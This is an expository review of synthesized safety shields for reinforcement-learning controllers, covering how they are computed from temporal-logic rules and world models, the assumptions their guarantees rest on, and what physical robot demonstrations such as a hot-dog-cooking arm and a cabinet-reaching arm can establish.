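# Physical robot tests of synthesized safety shields and what they establish

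## What a synthesized shield guarantees, and on what assumptions

A shield is a runtime component that restricts or replaces a controller's actions so that a machine keeps a stated safety rule. Engineers use shields mainly with trained controllers, because nobody can tell by inspecting a trained neural network whether it will ever drive into a wall. Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their inputs, and members of the same group soon applied it to machines that learn. Most of the evidence since then comes from simulation, but a few teams have put shields on real robot arms, wheeled and legged robots, and model cars. What their tests can establish depends first on what a shield guarantees.

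In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns a policy (a way of choosing actions) that earns as much total reward as possible. This process does not prevent dangerous actions, because the agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and even the learned policy may choose unsafe ones.

A synthesized shield is one that a program computes from two inputs, a formal safety rule and a model of the world.

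### From a rule to a shield

The rule is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary true-or-false logic: G for "always", X for "at the next step", F for "eventually" and U for "until". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), one of the first papers to put a shield on a reinforcement learner, uses a hot-water tank as its running example. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow, written as G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, this requirement is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

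These are safety rules in a technical sense that is narrower than the everyday one. If a run breaks such a rule, some finite part of the run is enough to show it. "The robot eventually reaches its charger" is not a safety rule in this sense, because at any moment the robot might still get there.

A standard translation turns a safety rule into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads what happens at each step and enters a bad state once something breaks the rule. Its states serve as memory. The rule "never touch the wall" needs only one good state and one bad state. The valve rule needs six good states to track how long ago the valve last moved.

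On its own, the automaton can only detect a breach. Preventing one requires looking ahead. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before anything abnormal has happened. The computation therefore also needs an abstraction, a finite model of the continuous motion of the machine and its surroundings. The abstraction may be crude, but it must permit every sequence of actions and observations that the real system can produce. It may also permit sequences that never occur. For the tank, it consists of a hundred water levels, an inflow of 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and an outflow of 0 to 1 litres a second. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent is there to learn about.

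The next step combines the two machines into one, called their product. Each of its states pairs an automaton state, which tracks progress through the rule, with the abstraction's state for the physical system. Six automaton states and a hundred water levels give 600 pairs, and one merged losing state and one merged winning state bring the total to 602. The algorithm then solves a safety game over these states. In each turn, the environment makes any move the abstraction permits and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if play ever reaches a bad state.

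*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes solving the game backward. The algorithm starts with the set of states that already break the rule. It then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can answer any controller action with a move into the set, and stops when a pass adds nothing new. The running time is linear in the size of the game graph. The states left outside the set form the winning region, from which the controller can avoid breaking the rule forever. The finished shield is little more than a lookup table that permits, in each state, exactly those actions that keep play inside the winning region whatever the environment does next.

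For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and may let in two litres a second, and the outflow may be zero, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100 before the valve can close. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is some system consistent with the abstraction in which that action carries a real chance of a later breach, whatever the learner does afterwards.

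### A robot and a wall

A much smaller example shows the whole procedure. A robot is d cells from a wall and moves toward it at a speed v of 0, 1 or 2 cells a step. At each step, it may change its speed by at most 1 before it moves. The rule is G(d > 0), and a robot that reaches or overshoots d = 0 has crashed.

The computation works backward from the crash. At d = 1 and v = 2, the robot can hold its speed or slow to 1, and either choice carries it into the wall. This state therefore joins the losing set, even though the robot has not yet broken a rule. The next pass finds no other state whose every option leads to a crash or to this one, so the computation stops. The winning region is every state with d of at least 1, except d = 1 with v = 2. The table gives the speeds that the shield then permits for the next step.

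| Distance to wall | Current speed 0 | Current speed 1 | Current speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none: already lost |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 only |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 only |
| 4 or more | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

At d = 2 and v = 2, the shield permits only slowing to 1, because holding speed would hit the wall at once. At d = 3 and v = 2, it also forbids holding speed. Doing so would not cause a crash on that step, but it would leave the robot one cell from the wall at speed 2, which is the lost state. A monitor that checked only the next position would have allowed the move.

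Now suppose the floor is wet. The robot is at d = 2 with v = 2, the controller proposes to hold speed, and the shield slows the robot to 1 instead. According to the model, the robot arrives at d = 1 with speed 1 and can stop on the following step. But the wheels slip one cell further than the model allows for, so d becomes 0 and the robot hits the wall. No component malfunctioned, and the shield did what the game prescribed, but the model did not cover a floor this slippery.

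One can repair this by making slip a move in the game, so that the environment may add one cell to any step in which the robot moves. The same backward computation then finds d = 2 with v = 2 lost as well, and a robot at full speed has to start slowing five cells out instead of three. It now survives the wet floor, brakes earlier than it needs to on a dry one, and still has no protection against a slip of two cells. (How large a margin a real machine needs depends on cell size, speed and delay.)

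### Where the shield sits, and how much risk it accepts

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two positions for a shield. A preemptive shield acts before the controller chooses and gives it a list of safe actions. A post-posed shield acts after the controller chooses and replaces the action if it is unsafe. At d = 2 and v = 2, the preemptive shield would list only "slow to 1". If the controller chose "hold speed" in that state, the post-posed shield would replace it with "slow to 1".

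A correcting shield suits a robot whose controller is already finished, because the controller needs no information about the shield. It also leaves a record of interventions, the moments when the shield blocks or changes a proposed action. A list-giving shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A controller working from that list proposes no forbidden actions, so there are no interventions to count. In one refinement of the correcting shield, the controller ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues consider both punishing the learner for corrected actions and rewarding it as if no correction had occurred. Under either scheme, the trained controller may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training.

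Shields also differ in how much risk they allow. A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to a breach under some behaviour of the environment, however improbable. If no action is safe against every possibility, no strict shield exists. A delivery drone, for example, cannot rule out every collision with other aircraft that fly erratically.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore replaced the hostile environment with a random one. They estimate from observation how often other agents make each move. A model checker, a program that computes whether or how probably a model meets a specification, then calculates the probability of a breach if the controller takes a given action and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits an action when δ times this probability is no greater than the lowest probability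 among the available actions. If δ is 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and if δ is 0.5, it permits actions with up to twice the minimum risk. It always permits at least one action. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pranger and Könighofer instead use a fixed limit on risk and fall back to the least risky actions when none meets it.

A probabilistic guarantee usually covers only a limited number of steps, because over unlimited time even a tiny risk per step makes a violation nearly certain, and errors in an estimated model accumulate. Jansen and colleagues looked ten steps ahead in a simulated game of Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the player won 4 per cent of training games without the shield and 84 per cent with it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shield raised the score, but the player won no games with or without it because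 looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being encircled.

The limit also applies to each decision separately, not to the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of decisions in which one action carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, under a rule that allows 10 per cent over four steps. The shield permits the risky action every time because the controller could still act safely afterwards. A controller that takes it four times in a row runs a risk of about 34 per cent. So a probabilistic shield with a 10 per cent limit does not by itself ensure that a robot fails in at most 10 per cent of its trials.

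### The guarantee is a conditional

If five assumptions hold, a strict shield guarantees that no run ever breaks the rule, whatever the controller proposes and however long it runs. The method is attractive mainly because none of these assumptions is about the controller, which may be a half-trained network or a random number generator.

1. Model coverage: the abstraction permits every motion that the real machine and its surroundings can make, including a motor's failure to carry out a command. The wet floor violated this assumption. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with part of the gap by proof: it computes a shield on a finite abstraction, deploys it on a more detailed model, and defines soundness for the detailed one. But the detailed model is a model too. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box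 Environments*, start with no model and learn one during training, and their shields accordingly reduce the number of undesired events without excluding them.

2. Correct labelling: the step that turns sensor data into the true-or-false facts that the automaton reads gets them right. In Pranger and Könighofer's software the user writes this step as an ordinary Python function, and the guarantee takes its output as given. Könighofer and colleagues concede that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A robot moving at speed 1, one cell from the wall, that measures two cells may keep rolling, with the shield's permission, into the wall.

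3. Timely observation: the facts describe the present state and not an earlier one. A robot at d = 2 and v = 2 whose last reading still shows d = 4 has permission to hold speed and crash. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) warns that ignoring delays can cause safety-critical failures, and *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) gives an algorithm that builds the delay into the game.

4. Adequate rule: the formula captures the harm that people want to prevent. G(d > 0) covers the wall. It does not cover the load that slides off when the robot brakes, or the person standing behind it.

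5. Safe start: the run begins inside the winning region. For a robot that someone switches on at d = 1 and v = 2, no shield can help. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the corresponding statement for a class of rules that also includes goals: a run stays in the winning region provided that its first state meets the start condition and every later step meets the assumptions about the environment. For states outside the region designers supply a fallback such as braking or landing. It may be a sensible one, but the guarantee does not extend to it.

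A shield's guarantee depends on the abstraction covering the robot's actual behaviour. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins if the observed behaviour departs from the abstraction, and the game enters what they call a paradise state. This rule is reasonable because no strategy could hold against an environment free to do anything. But it also means that once a real robot moves in a way the model excludes, the computation places no further demand on the shield. Their correctness proof likewise allows the rule's error state to be reached only after the abstraction has turned out to be wrong.

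A shield that tracks the abstraction can detect some failures of coverage by flagging observations that the model excludes. In the wall example, it would raise the flag at the moment of impact. But a wrong or late label usually looks like any other reading, and a clause missing from the rule leaves no trace in the shield's data. A robot can therefore crash even when the log shows that the shield behaved correctly at every step.

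### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. In the first, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Synthesizing the shield took 2 seconds on a desktop computer. In the second, on a 15-by-9 grid, the robot also had to avoid another agent circling the centre, and synthesis took 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded learners accumulated negative rewards. On the larger grid, only one learner found the best path, a shielded one that submitted three ranked actions and was not penalized for corrections. The learners that submitted a single action or were penalized settled on a worse route.

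The car experiment comes closer to robotics. A simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area, moving 3 pixels a step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield received a signal showing which side of the car was less than 60 pixels from a wall. Synthesizing this shield also took 2 seconds. The shielded car learned faster and, according to the paper, "never crashes", while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

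The version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2018 reports the same result for the car as the preprint but differs in some details. It covers only the correcting kind of shield, removes the bombs from the smaller grid, gives a time of under 2 seconds for both grids, and describes the wall signal as coming from eight sensors spaced around the car. It also replaces the preprint's submarine game with Pac-Man.

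The absence of crashes in the grid experiments shows rather little about safety. These experiments used a "precise abstraction", so the model matched the simulated world exactly. The program could read the labels straight from the simulator, nothing arrived late, and the simulator and the rule defined a crash the same way. With all five assumptions true by construction, the theorem predicts zero crashes, and a crash would have pointed to a programming error. The informative findings are that synthesis took seconds and that the shield did not harm learning and often sped it up.

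The car is a slightly harder case because its position and heading vary almost continuously, while the shield received only a coarse signal. It still had room to turn away, because the warning came at 60 pixels and the car's tightest turning circle, at 3 pixels and 7.5 degrees per step, has a radius of about 23 pixels.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable, which seems right, and that the effort was worthwhile in their experiments.

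Later claims followed their way of presenting results, in which a shielded learner runs beside an unshielded one, has no violations, and earns higher rewards sooner. Könighofer and colleagues did the same in 2025 with two simulated drones, one of them modelled as actively trying to cause a collision. The shielded learner never violated the rule and learned in a fraction of the time. The researchers write that shielding has only recently reached robotics and autonomous driving, and they call these applications first steps. Saying that a shielded robot never crashed is a much stronger claim for a physical robot than for one in a grid world, because no simulator makes the shield's assumptions true.

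### Four systems under one name

The robot's type of shield also matters, because published work describes four kinds of system as shields or makes very similar claims about them.

The shields described so far are synthesized, meaning that an algorithm computes them before the robot moves by solving a game or running a model checker. They account for every response the environment can make in the model.

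Other systems use an automaton to check a finished plan, perhaps a list of steps that a language model wrote, and reject it if any step breaks the rule. This method does not involve solving a game. It checks one intended sequence and usually assumes that each step does what its name suggests. It can guarantee that an accepted plan obeys the rule as written. The plan "Approach the wall, stop, turn left" passes such a check, but the check does not affect whether the moving robot stops in time.

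An automaton can also guide learning by tracking how far the agent has got in satisfying a specification. The training procedure uses this information to steer exploration or assign rewards and penalties. Jansen and colleagues cite several such methods as related work. A robot trained this way will probably brake before a wall, because crashes reduced its reward during training. But no component blocks unsafe actions, and as Könighofer and colleagues point out, penalties don't guarantee that the agent will never choose one.

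Continuous filters work directly on positions and velocities instead of dividing them into cells. A reachability filter computes every position the robot could reach and rejects actions that could lead to a collision. A control barrier function is a formula over continuous states, and the controller must keep its value above zero. For the wall, a natural candidate is d − v²/(2b), the distance left after a full stop, where d is the distance to the wall in metres, v is the speed in metres per second and b is the braking deceleration. Proofs for these filters can be as strict as those for synthesized shields, and they also depend on a model, in this case one of continuous motion.

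Even overlapping groups of authors draw the line between filters and shields differently. In 2020, Jansen and colleagues listed control barrier functions as work related to their own shields. The 2025 survey, which shares four of its five authors with that paper, treats a method by Kochdumper and colleagues for systems with nonlinear dynamics as a form of shielding. That method uses zonotopes, a type of symmetric many-sided shape. The broader usage is fine, but it makes the evidence easy to miscount. If a legged robot avoids obstacles using a barrier function, that is evidence about the barrier function and the motion model it relies on, but it doesn't show whether a shield computed on a grid of cells would have done the same.

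## Three views of what a robot demonstration can prove

Suppose a team puts the wall shield on a real wheeled robot, lets a half-trained network drive, sends the robot toward a wall thirty times and sees no crash. Researchers would disagree about what the team has learned. On what one may call the proof view, the runs show that a real machine can meet the shield's assumptions, and the theorem guarantees safety when those assumptions hold. On the model-gap view, the runs are mainly evidence about the brakes and the motor controller, which the theorem leaves out. On the exposure view, a safety claim needs far more than thirty runs on one floor, under conditions that nobody arranged. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, but there are serious arguments for each.

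### The proof view

A trained network can behave in more ways than anyone can test, and each retraining changes its behaviour, so thirty clean runs with last month's network are weak evidence about this month's. A shield's guarantee does not depend on how the network behaves, so the proof still holds when engineers replace the network.

The drawback is that someone has to build the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, and defend it partly by comparing shields with earlier methods that computed a robot's whole controller from a model. Those methods need an abstraction that is both faithful and precise, which is hard to obtain in practice and takes a lot of computation to use. A shield's abstraction has to cover only what is relevant to the safety rule, and the computation needed to build the shield depends on that part alone.

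The earlier methods gave the same kind of guarantee for robots with no learned component. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005) used model checkers to find a discrete plan that satisfies an LTL-style formula, then translated the plan into continuous motion. Their central guarantee is that if the plan satisfies the formula, the motion does too.

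A plan of that kind is fixed in advance. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, extended the approach to robots that react to their sensors. They divide the floor into convex polygons and give each one a proposition that is true when the robot is inside it. Each sensor also supplies a true-or-false value. The user writes a task such as "If you see Mika, go to room P3, otherwise stay where you are", and an algorithm computes an automaton that carries it out for any sensor values. As the automaton changes state, it switches on continuous controllers that drive the robot from one polygon to the next. If no controller can guarantee the task, the algorithm produces none, and the user learns that something is wrong with the task description.

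The formula has the form φₑ ⇒ φₛ, where φₑ describes how the environment may behave and φₛ describes what the robot must do. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so if the environment violates φₑ, the formula holds whatever the robot does and no longer guarantees φₛ. The paradise state in a shield's game works the same way. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also assume perfect sensors, a fully known environment and a robot that moves at whatever velocity the controller commands.

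People who hold the proof view can accept all of this, because they state the conditions openly. In *Synthesis for Robots*, their review of the field, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) write that correctness applies at the level of the model and that this "does not mean that a robot will never fail". What happens in the physical run depends on how well the model matches reality. They still call the guarantee a strong indicator of success, especially compared with the usual practice of assembling components by hand and relying on extensive testing to find mistakes. Synthesis removes human implementation errors, and when it fails, it can show the user the conditions under which the robot would have broken the rule.

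On this view, the guarantee transfers to the robot only if the robot can carry out every transition in the synthesized controller. According to the review, it can when designers divide the workspace into suitable cells or build the controller from a library of tested motions, but a motion planner that searches for a path might not be able to realize every transition. A physical test can reveal a transition that the robot cannot perform, and a modest number of runs may be enough to try each one. In *Synthesis for robots*, the abstract of a talk, Kress-Gazit says the larger ambition is to "bypass the manual programming and testing cycle".

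Controllers of this kind have run on physical robots. In the context of the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, Maniatopoulos and colleagues used synthesis to generate code for the high-level behaviour of the humanoid robot Atlas and demonstrated it on the robot. High-level behaviour means the choice of what to do next, while other software keeps the robot balanced. Such demonstrations are evidence that a finite model can be used to direct a real machine through a task. Because they involved no learned controller, they are not evidence that a shield catches a learned controller's mistakes.

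### The model-gap view

Most of what makes a robot dangerous is continuous: its momentum, the grip of its wheels, the force in its arm, the delay before its brakes engage. A shield on a grid works with discrete actions such as "slow to 1", which a motor cannot execute directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2023) points out this limitation of the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues and of other methods for discrete actions, which need a low-level controller to convert each action into continuous commands on a machine with continuous inputs. If that controller brakes late, the robot arrives in a state that the shield's table does not account for, and the proof does not explain the error.

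Krasowski and colleagues propose to avoid discrete actions. Under their rule, a small robot must turn away from a moving obstacle in a prescribed direction whenever straight-line prediction brings the two within 0.4 metres of each other during the next second. They start from an existing controller that they believe to be safe, add random disturbances to its commands within set bounds, and run it 50 times on a model of the robot. If it keeps the rule in every run, a learning agent may adjust the commands within the same bounds. They then test the trained agent in the same way. From the 50 runs they conclude, with 92.3 per cent confidence, that the disturbed controller behaves safely with a probability of 95 per cent. The agent may change the speed by at most 2 millimetres a second and the turning rate by at most 0.01 radians a second, so almost all of the behaviour is still that of the original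 controller.

They did run the trained agent on hardware, in the Robotarium, a testbed of small robots that researchers operate remotely. The paper shows example trajectories but gives no count of physical runs. The agent sent speeds and turning rates, which the Robotarium's own controller converted into motor signals. Their objection therefore applies to their own test in a milder form, because a component outside the model still took the last step. All 50 runs behind the guarantee took place on the model, so the robot test added nothing to the stated probability. It showed that the method can run on a real machine in real time, which is the role the proof view assigns to such a test.

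Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) object to discrete shields on different grounds. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they call the restriction to discrete states and actions "overly restrictive" for applications such as robotics, where both are usually continuous and the dynamics nonlinear. A shield that uses real numbers can model the robot's motion more accurately and correct it more gently. The wall shield can choose only among speeds 0, 1 and 2, whereas a continuous shield can pick the safe speed nearest to the one the controller proposed.

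Kim and colleagues' main example is a simulated robot that navigates without a map, using lidar, which measures the distance to obstacles along a set of beams. The rule forbids a turn if any beam is shorter than a threshold calculated from the robot's motion, and it forbids a forward step longer than the free distance ahead. Before the robot moves, a program checks that some safe action exists for every possible reading. In 500 runs per agent, the two fully trained agents collided about 3 per cent of the time without the shield and never with it. The researchers also removed one agent's lidar readings to make it dangerous. It collided in 78 per cent of runs without a shield and in none with the collision rule.

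When Kim and colleagues added a second rule to stop the robot from going in circles, this agent collided in about 1 per cent of runs, despite the completed proof. They attribute the collisions to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings and write that more lidar beams would prevent them. The sensor data was inadequate even though the model of motion was exact enough. A continuous shield can therefore remove the mismatch between the grid and the robot's motion without making the labelling assumption any more reliable. A robot heading for a wall also has little time to compute a safe alternative action, and they list this computation time as an open problem.

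People who build synthesized shields make much the same complaint. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) write that shields limited to true-or-false propositions are unusable in many real domains, including those with continuous inputs. They let the rule contain numerical comparisons, such as y > 9. A program replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable, adds a formula recording which combinations can occur, and passes the result to an ordinary synthesis tool, which still solves a finite game.

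On the model-gap view, discrete guarantees cover too little of a real robot. Krasowski, Kim, Rodríguez and their co-authors all think this, but none of them concludes that a guarantee about a finite model is worthless, and their arguments don't support that stronger claim. A supporter of proofs can also reasonably reply that the model can be widened, as with the wet floor. It is still disputed how anyone knows that the wheels never slip further than the game allows, and only measurements on the robot can settle that.

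### The exposure view

A shield's designers can check only the assumptions they have thought of. Long operation under real conditions is the one method that can reveal hazards nobody has identified in advance. This leads easily to the view that confidence in physical safety should depend on how much the robot has operated, and where.

The best-known arguments come from reliability engineering and were not about shields. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing can confirm the extremely low failure rates required of software on which lives depend. They argued that running several separately written versions of a program, so that one can compensate when another fails, does not solve this problem. The method works only if the versions fail independently, and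 no experiment can show that they do at such low failure rates.

A robot's shield is supposed to catch the network's errors, but the two often read the same sensors. If a sensor overestimates a distance, the network may keep the robot moving and the shield may fail to stop it. Because one sensor error can cause both failures, one cannot calculate the chance of both by simply multiplying their separate probabilities.

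*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies related reasoning to self-driving cars. Deaths and injuries are so rare per mile driven that a test fleet would have to drive an impractical distance to demonstrate that its cars cause fewer of them. The report concludes that developers need other methods alongside test driving to supply the evidence.

Both works therefore give good reason to be unimpressed by a robot that survived thirty runs, or three thousand. They also show that the standard is often out of reach, and supporters of proofs can reply that this is why a proof is needed. That reply is only partly convincing, because a proof shifts the burden of evidence from the whole robot to the proof's assumptions, and some of those, such as the greatest possible slip, also concern rare events.

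Kim and colleagues show on a small scale what testing can miss. They ran a shielded agent for 500 simulated episodes in each of several configurations and counted how often the shield could find no safe action. This never happened in one configuration, so a tester would have passed it, but the formal check showed that its model still contained situations without a safe action. Neither the check nor the simulated episodes could have revealed a hazard that the model left out.

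### Common ground and five disputes

Nobody in this debate claims that shielded robots are in wide use. Könighofer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with Alshiekh, is if anything more modest about the method today. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer describe shielding as a "widely studied theoretical approach" that has seen few applications in reinforcement learning research, let alone on robots. They blame a lack of convenient software, which they set out to supply, and the work of modelling, because reducing a realistic environment to a model that preserves the guarantee takes considerable expertise. Their tools generate the model automatically for a family of small grid worlds, where this reduction is easiest.

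Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, report that applications of reinforcement learning to real robots are "still limited", partly because random exploration can damage the robot or its surroundings. This remark is about reinforcement learning in general. Their own "shield" is a filter built from control barrier functions, which they tested in simulation. Its guarantee holds only if there is a known upper limit on how hard outside disturbances can push the robot.

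All sides agree that the guarantees are conditional and that there is little experience with real machines. They disagree about how much a successful demonstration adds, and the dispute comes down to five questions.

1. When a robot arm with an automaton in its software stays safe, did the automaton keep it safe? An arm may also have speed limits, a motion planner and a person at the stop button. The proof view needs the credit to go to the automaton, and only a comparison with the automaton switched off can assign it.

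2. Does obeying rules about tasks amount to physical safety? A robot can respect "never enter the kitchen before the hall" perfectly and hit the door frame on the way in.

3. Does a guarantee computed on a grid hold for a moving machine? Here the model-gap view is at its strongest, and the answer depends on whether someone has measured how far the real motion strays from the cells.

4. Can so few trials support a claimed safety rate? On the proof view they don't have to, because the rate comes from the theorem. On the exposure view nothing else can support it.

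5. Do results from prepared rooms carry over to unstructured places? Laboratories have flat floors, good light and obstacles that the researchers chose, all of which help a shield's assumptions to hold.

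## Whether the automaton is what kept the robot arm safe

A robot arm can finish a task without hitting anything for several reasons. The network that drives the arm may have learned to avoid obstacles, a filter may have corrected its commands, the arm's own controller may have limited its speed, or the obstacles may have been far from any path the arm was likely to take. Two experiments on real arms used software that contains an automaton, but in both, another component did the blocking, and the collision rules were so simple that they hardly needed an automaton.

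### Two robots making hot dogs

In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) had two robots cook and serve a hot dog. A Kinova Jaco arm switched on a grill, cooked a sausage, placed it in a bun, applied ketchup and switched the grill off. A Baxter robot served the hot dog once a customer arrived.

The task description is a formula in truncated linear temporal logic, a variant of LTL for runs of limited length. Its basic statements are numerical comparisons, so a program can calculate a run's robustness, a number that measures how strongly the run satisfies or breaks the formula. For the statement s < 4, robustness is 4 − s, which is positive when the statement holds and negative when it fails. The team combines the task formula with a knowledge base of statements that hold for every task, such as that the gripper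 cannot be open and closed at once and that the hand stays in a safe region.

A program translates the combined formula into an automaton, with 22 states for cooking and 8 for serving. Each transition has a guard, the condition for taking it. Some transitions lead to trap states, from which the robot can no longer complete the task.

During training, the automaton determines the reward. At each step, the reward is the highest robustness among the guards on transitions that lead onward from the current state, excluding transitions that lead to traps. Suppose a robot has to come within 1 metre of a point A and then visit a point C. The robustness is −2 at 3 metres from A and −1.5 at 2.5 metres, so moving closer increases the reward. Once the robot is within 1 metre of A, the automaton changes state and the reward then depends on the distance to C. If the next transition depends on something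 the robot cannot influence, such as the arrival of a customer, the reward favours keeping still.

None of this blocks any of the robot's actions. In *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, Li and Belta (2019) tried an earlier version of the method on a simulated task, with a reward that also penalized the agent for approaching a trap state. They point out that the penalty does not prevent violations during learning, because the agent has to explore the traps to learn about them.

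In both versions, a control barrier function does the blocking. The program reads the guards on the transitions into trap states and turns them into values that must stay above zero, such as the distance h between the hand and the grill. At every step, h has to satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If the hand is 10 centimetres from the grill and α is 0.2, the hand may move at most 2 centimetres closer in one step. Suppose the network commands a movement of 5 centimetres toward the grill. An optimizer then finds the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality, in this case 3 centimetres back, and adds it to the command. If the network commands only 1 centimetre, the correction is zero.

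Li and colleagues call their barrier function a "shield", but they do not solve a game to obtain it. Unlike a game-solved shield, their barriers leave out every condition that the robot cannot influence. Their model of motion is also very simple. It tracks the hand's position and the gripper's opening, and the robot sets how fast each one changes, so the modelled hand can stop at any moment. The model therefore has no state like that of the robot one cell from the wall at speed 2, which is bound to crash, and checking one step ahead is enough. The real arms have momentum, which their own controllers had to handle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends largely on how closely the robot follows the computed path.

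The robots sensed only part of their surroundings. A motion-capture system tracked the grill, the ketchup and three plates. A webcam with an object detector estimated the probability that a hot dog was ready, and a green plate in the serving area represented a customer. Nothing tracked the sausage or the bun. The software inferred their positions from where they started and where the robot had put them, so a dropped sausage would have gone undetected. The researchers also specified the safe region in advance, requiring the hand to stay inside a box and outside an ellipsoid around the grill. The barrier checks the hand's position but not its orientation.

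The team trained the policy entirely in simulation, for six hours on the cooking task and three on the serving task, and then ran it directly on the robots. The article describes one example run step by step, and a film shows the robots working, but the article does not report how many physical runs there were or whether any failed.

The paper's comparisons concern the simulated training. With the barrier function on, the lowest barrier value stayed above zero throughout, meaning there were no safety violations. Without it, the value rose gradually as penalties taught the agent to avoid unsafe regions, but violations continued. The absence of violations with the barrier on is less impressive than it looks, because the policy produced a path without robot dynamics, so the simulated motion matched the barrier's model almost by construction.

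The team also tested six policies for each robot. Four were versions of the finished policy, with and without the barrier function and the knowledge base, and two were trained to imitate human demonstrations. Each policy had 30 trials, with the plates and ketchup in random positions. Adding the barrier function noticeably raised the success rate. Li and colleagues do not say where these trials took place, but they were probably simulated, since twelve policies with 30 trials each make 360 runs.

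The article attributes the improvement to the barrier function, which handled safety while the agent concentrated on the task, and which made training episodes longer by preventing violations that would have ended them. If that is right, little in training would have taught the finished network to avoid the grill, and the real arms may well have needed the barrier function. But the article reports no physical run without it.

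### A learned safety value in a cabinet

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses a neural network where Li and colleagues use a barrier function. Its method also starts by translating the task into an automaton. It then finds the dead ends, the states from which no path leads to completion. For each remaining state, it negates the guards on transitions into dead ends to get the condition the robot must keep while the automaton is in that state.

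In one example, a robot has to reach goal 1 or goal 2 without entering an unsafe region, and then reach goal 3. Until it reaches goal 1 or goal 2, the safety condition is "not in the unsafe region". After that, no transition leads to a dead end, so the condition no longer applies and the robot may cross the region on its way to goal 3.

The robustness of the current condition gives a safety reading at every step, which is negative during a breach. A network learns to predict the lowest reading that will occur if the robot takes a given action and follows its policy afterwards. The training target for this prediction, Q, is

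γ · min(reading now, Q at the next step) + (1 − γ) · reading now,

where γ starts at 0.8 and rises toward 1 during training. When γ is 1, the target is simply the lower of the present reading and the predicted future one.

With this target, the method can exclude actions that make a later crash unavoidable, as a safety game does. In the wall example, the robot is three cells from the wall at speed 2. If the reading is +1 in a safe state and −1 in a crash, the predicted minimum for holding speed is −1, because the next position is safe but every action from there leads to a crash. The method therefore excludes holding speed, as the shield does.

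A separate network estimates future reward. At each step, the robot considers only actions whose predicted minimum is above a limit, which Manganaris and colleagues set at zero, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If no action passes, it takes the action with the highest predicted minimum. During training, the agent ignored both networks 10 per cent of the time and acted at random.

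For the physical test, a UR5e arm with six degrees of freedom had to bring its hand to three points in a storage cabinet in a fixed order, without entering the wall or the table. Each of its six actions moved the hand one step up, down, left, right, forward or back. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly. The policy completed the task in all 16 simulated runs, and the researchers then deployed it on the real arm. They report that this succeeded, but don't give the number of physical runs in the article or its appendix.

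According to Manganaris and colleagues, the exact match let the real robot execute "policy actions based on the state of the simulation". This suggests that the network took its inputs from the simulated cabinet. If so, the network could not have reacted to a box left on the real shelf, and the physical test showed mainly that the arm could reproduce a safe sequence of movements.

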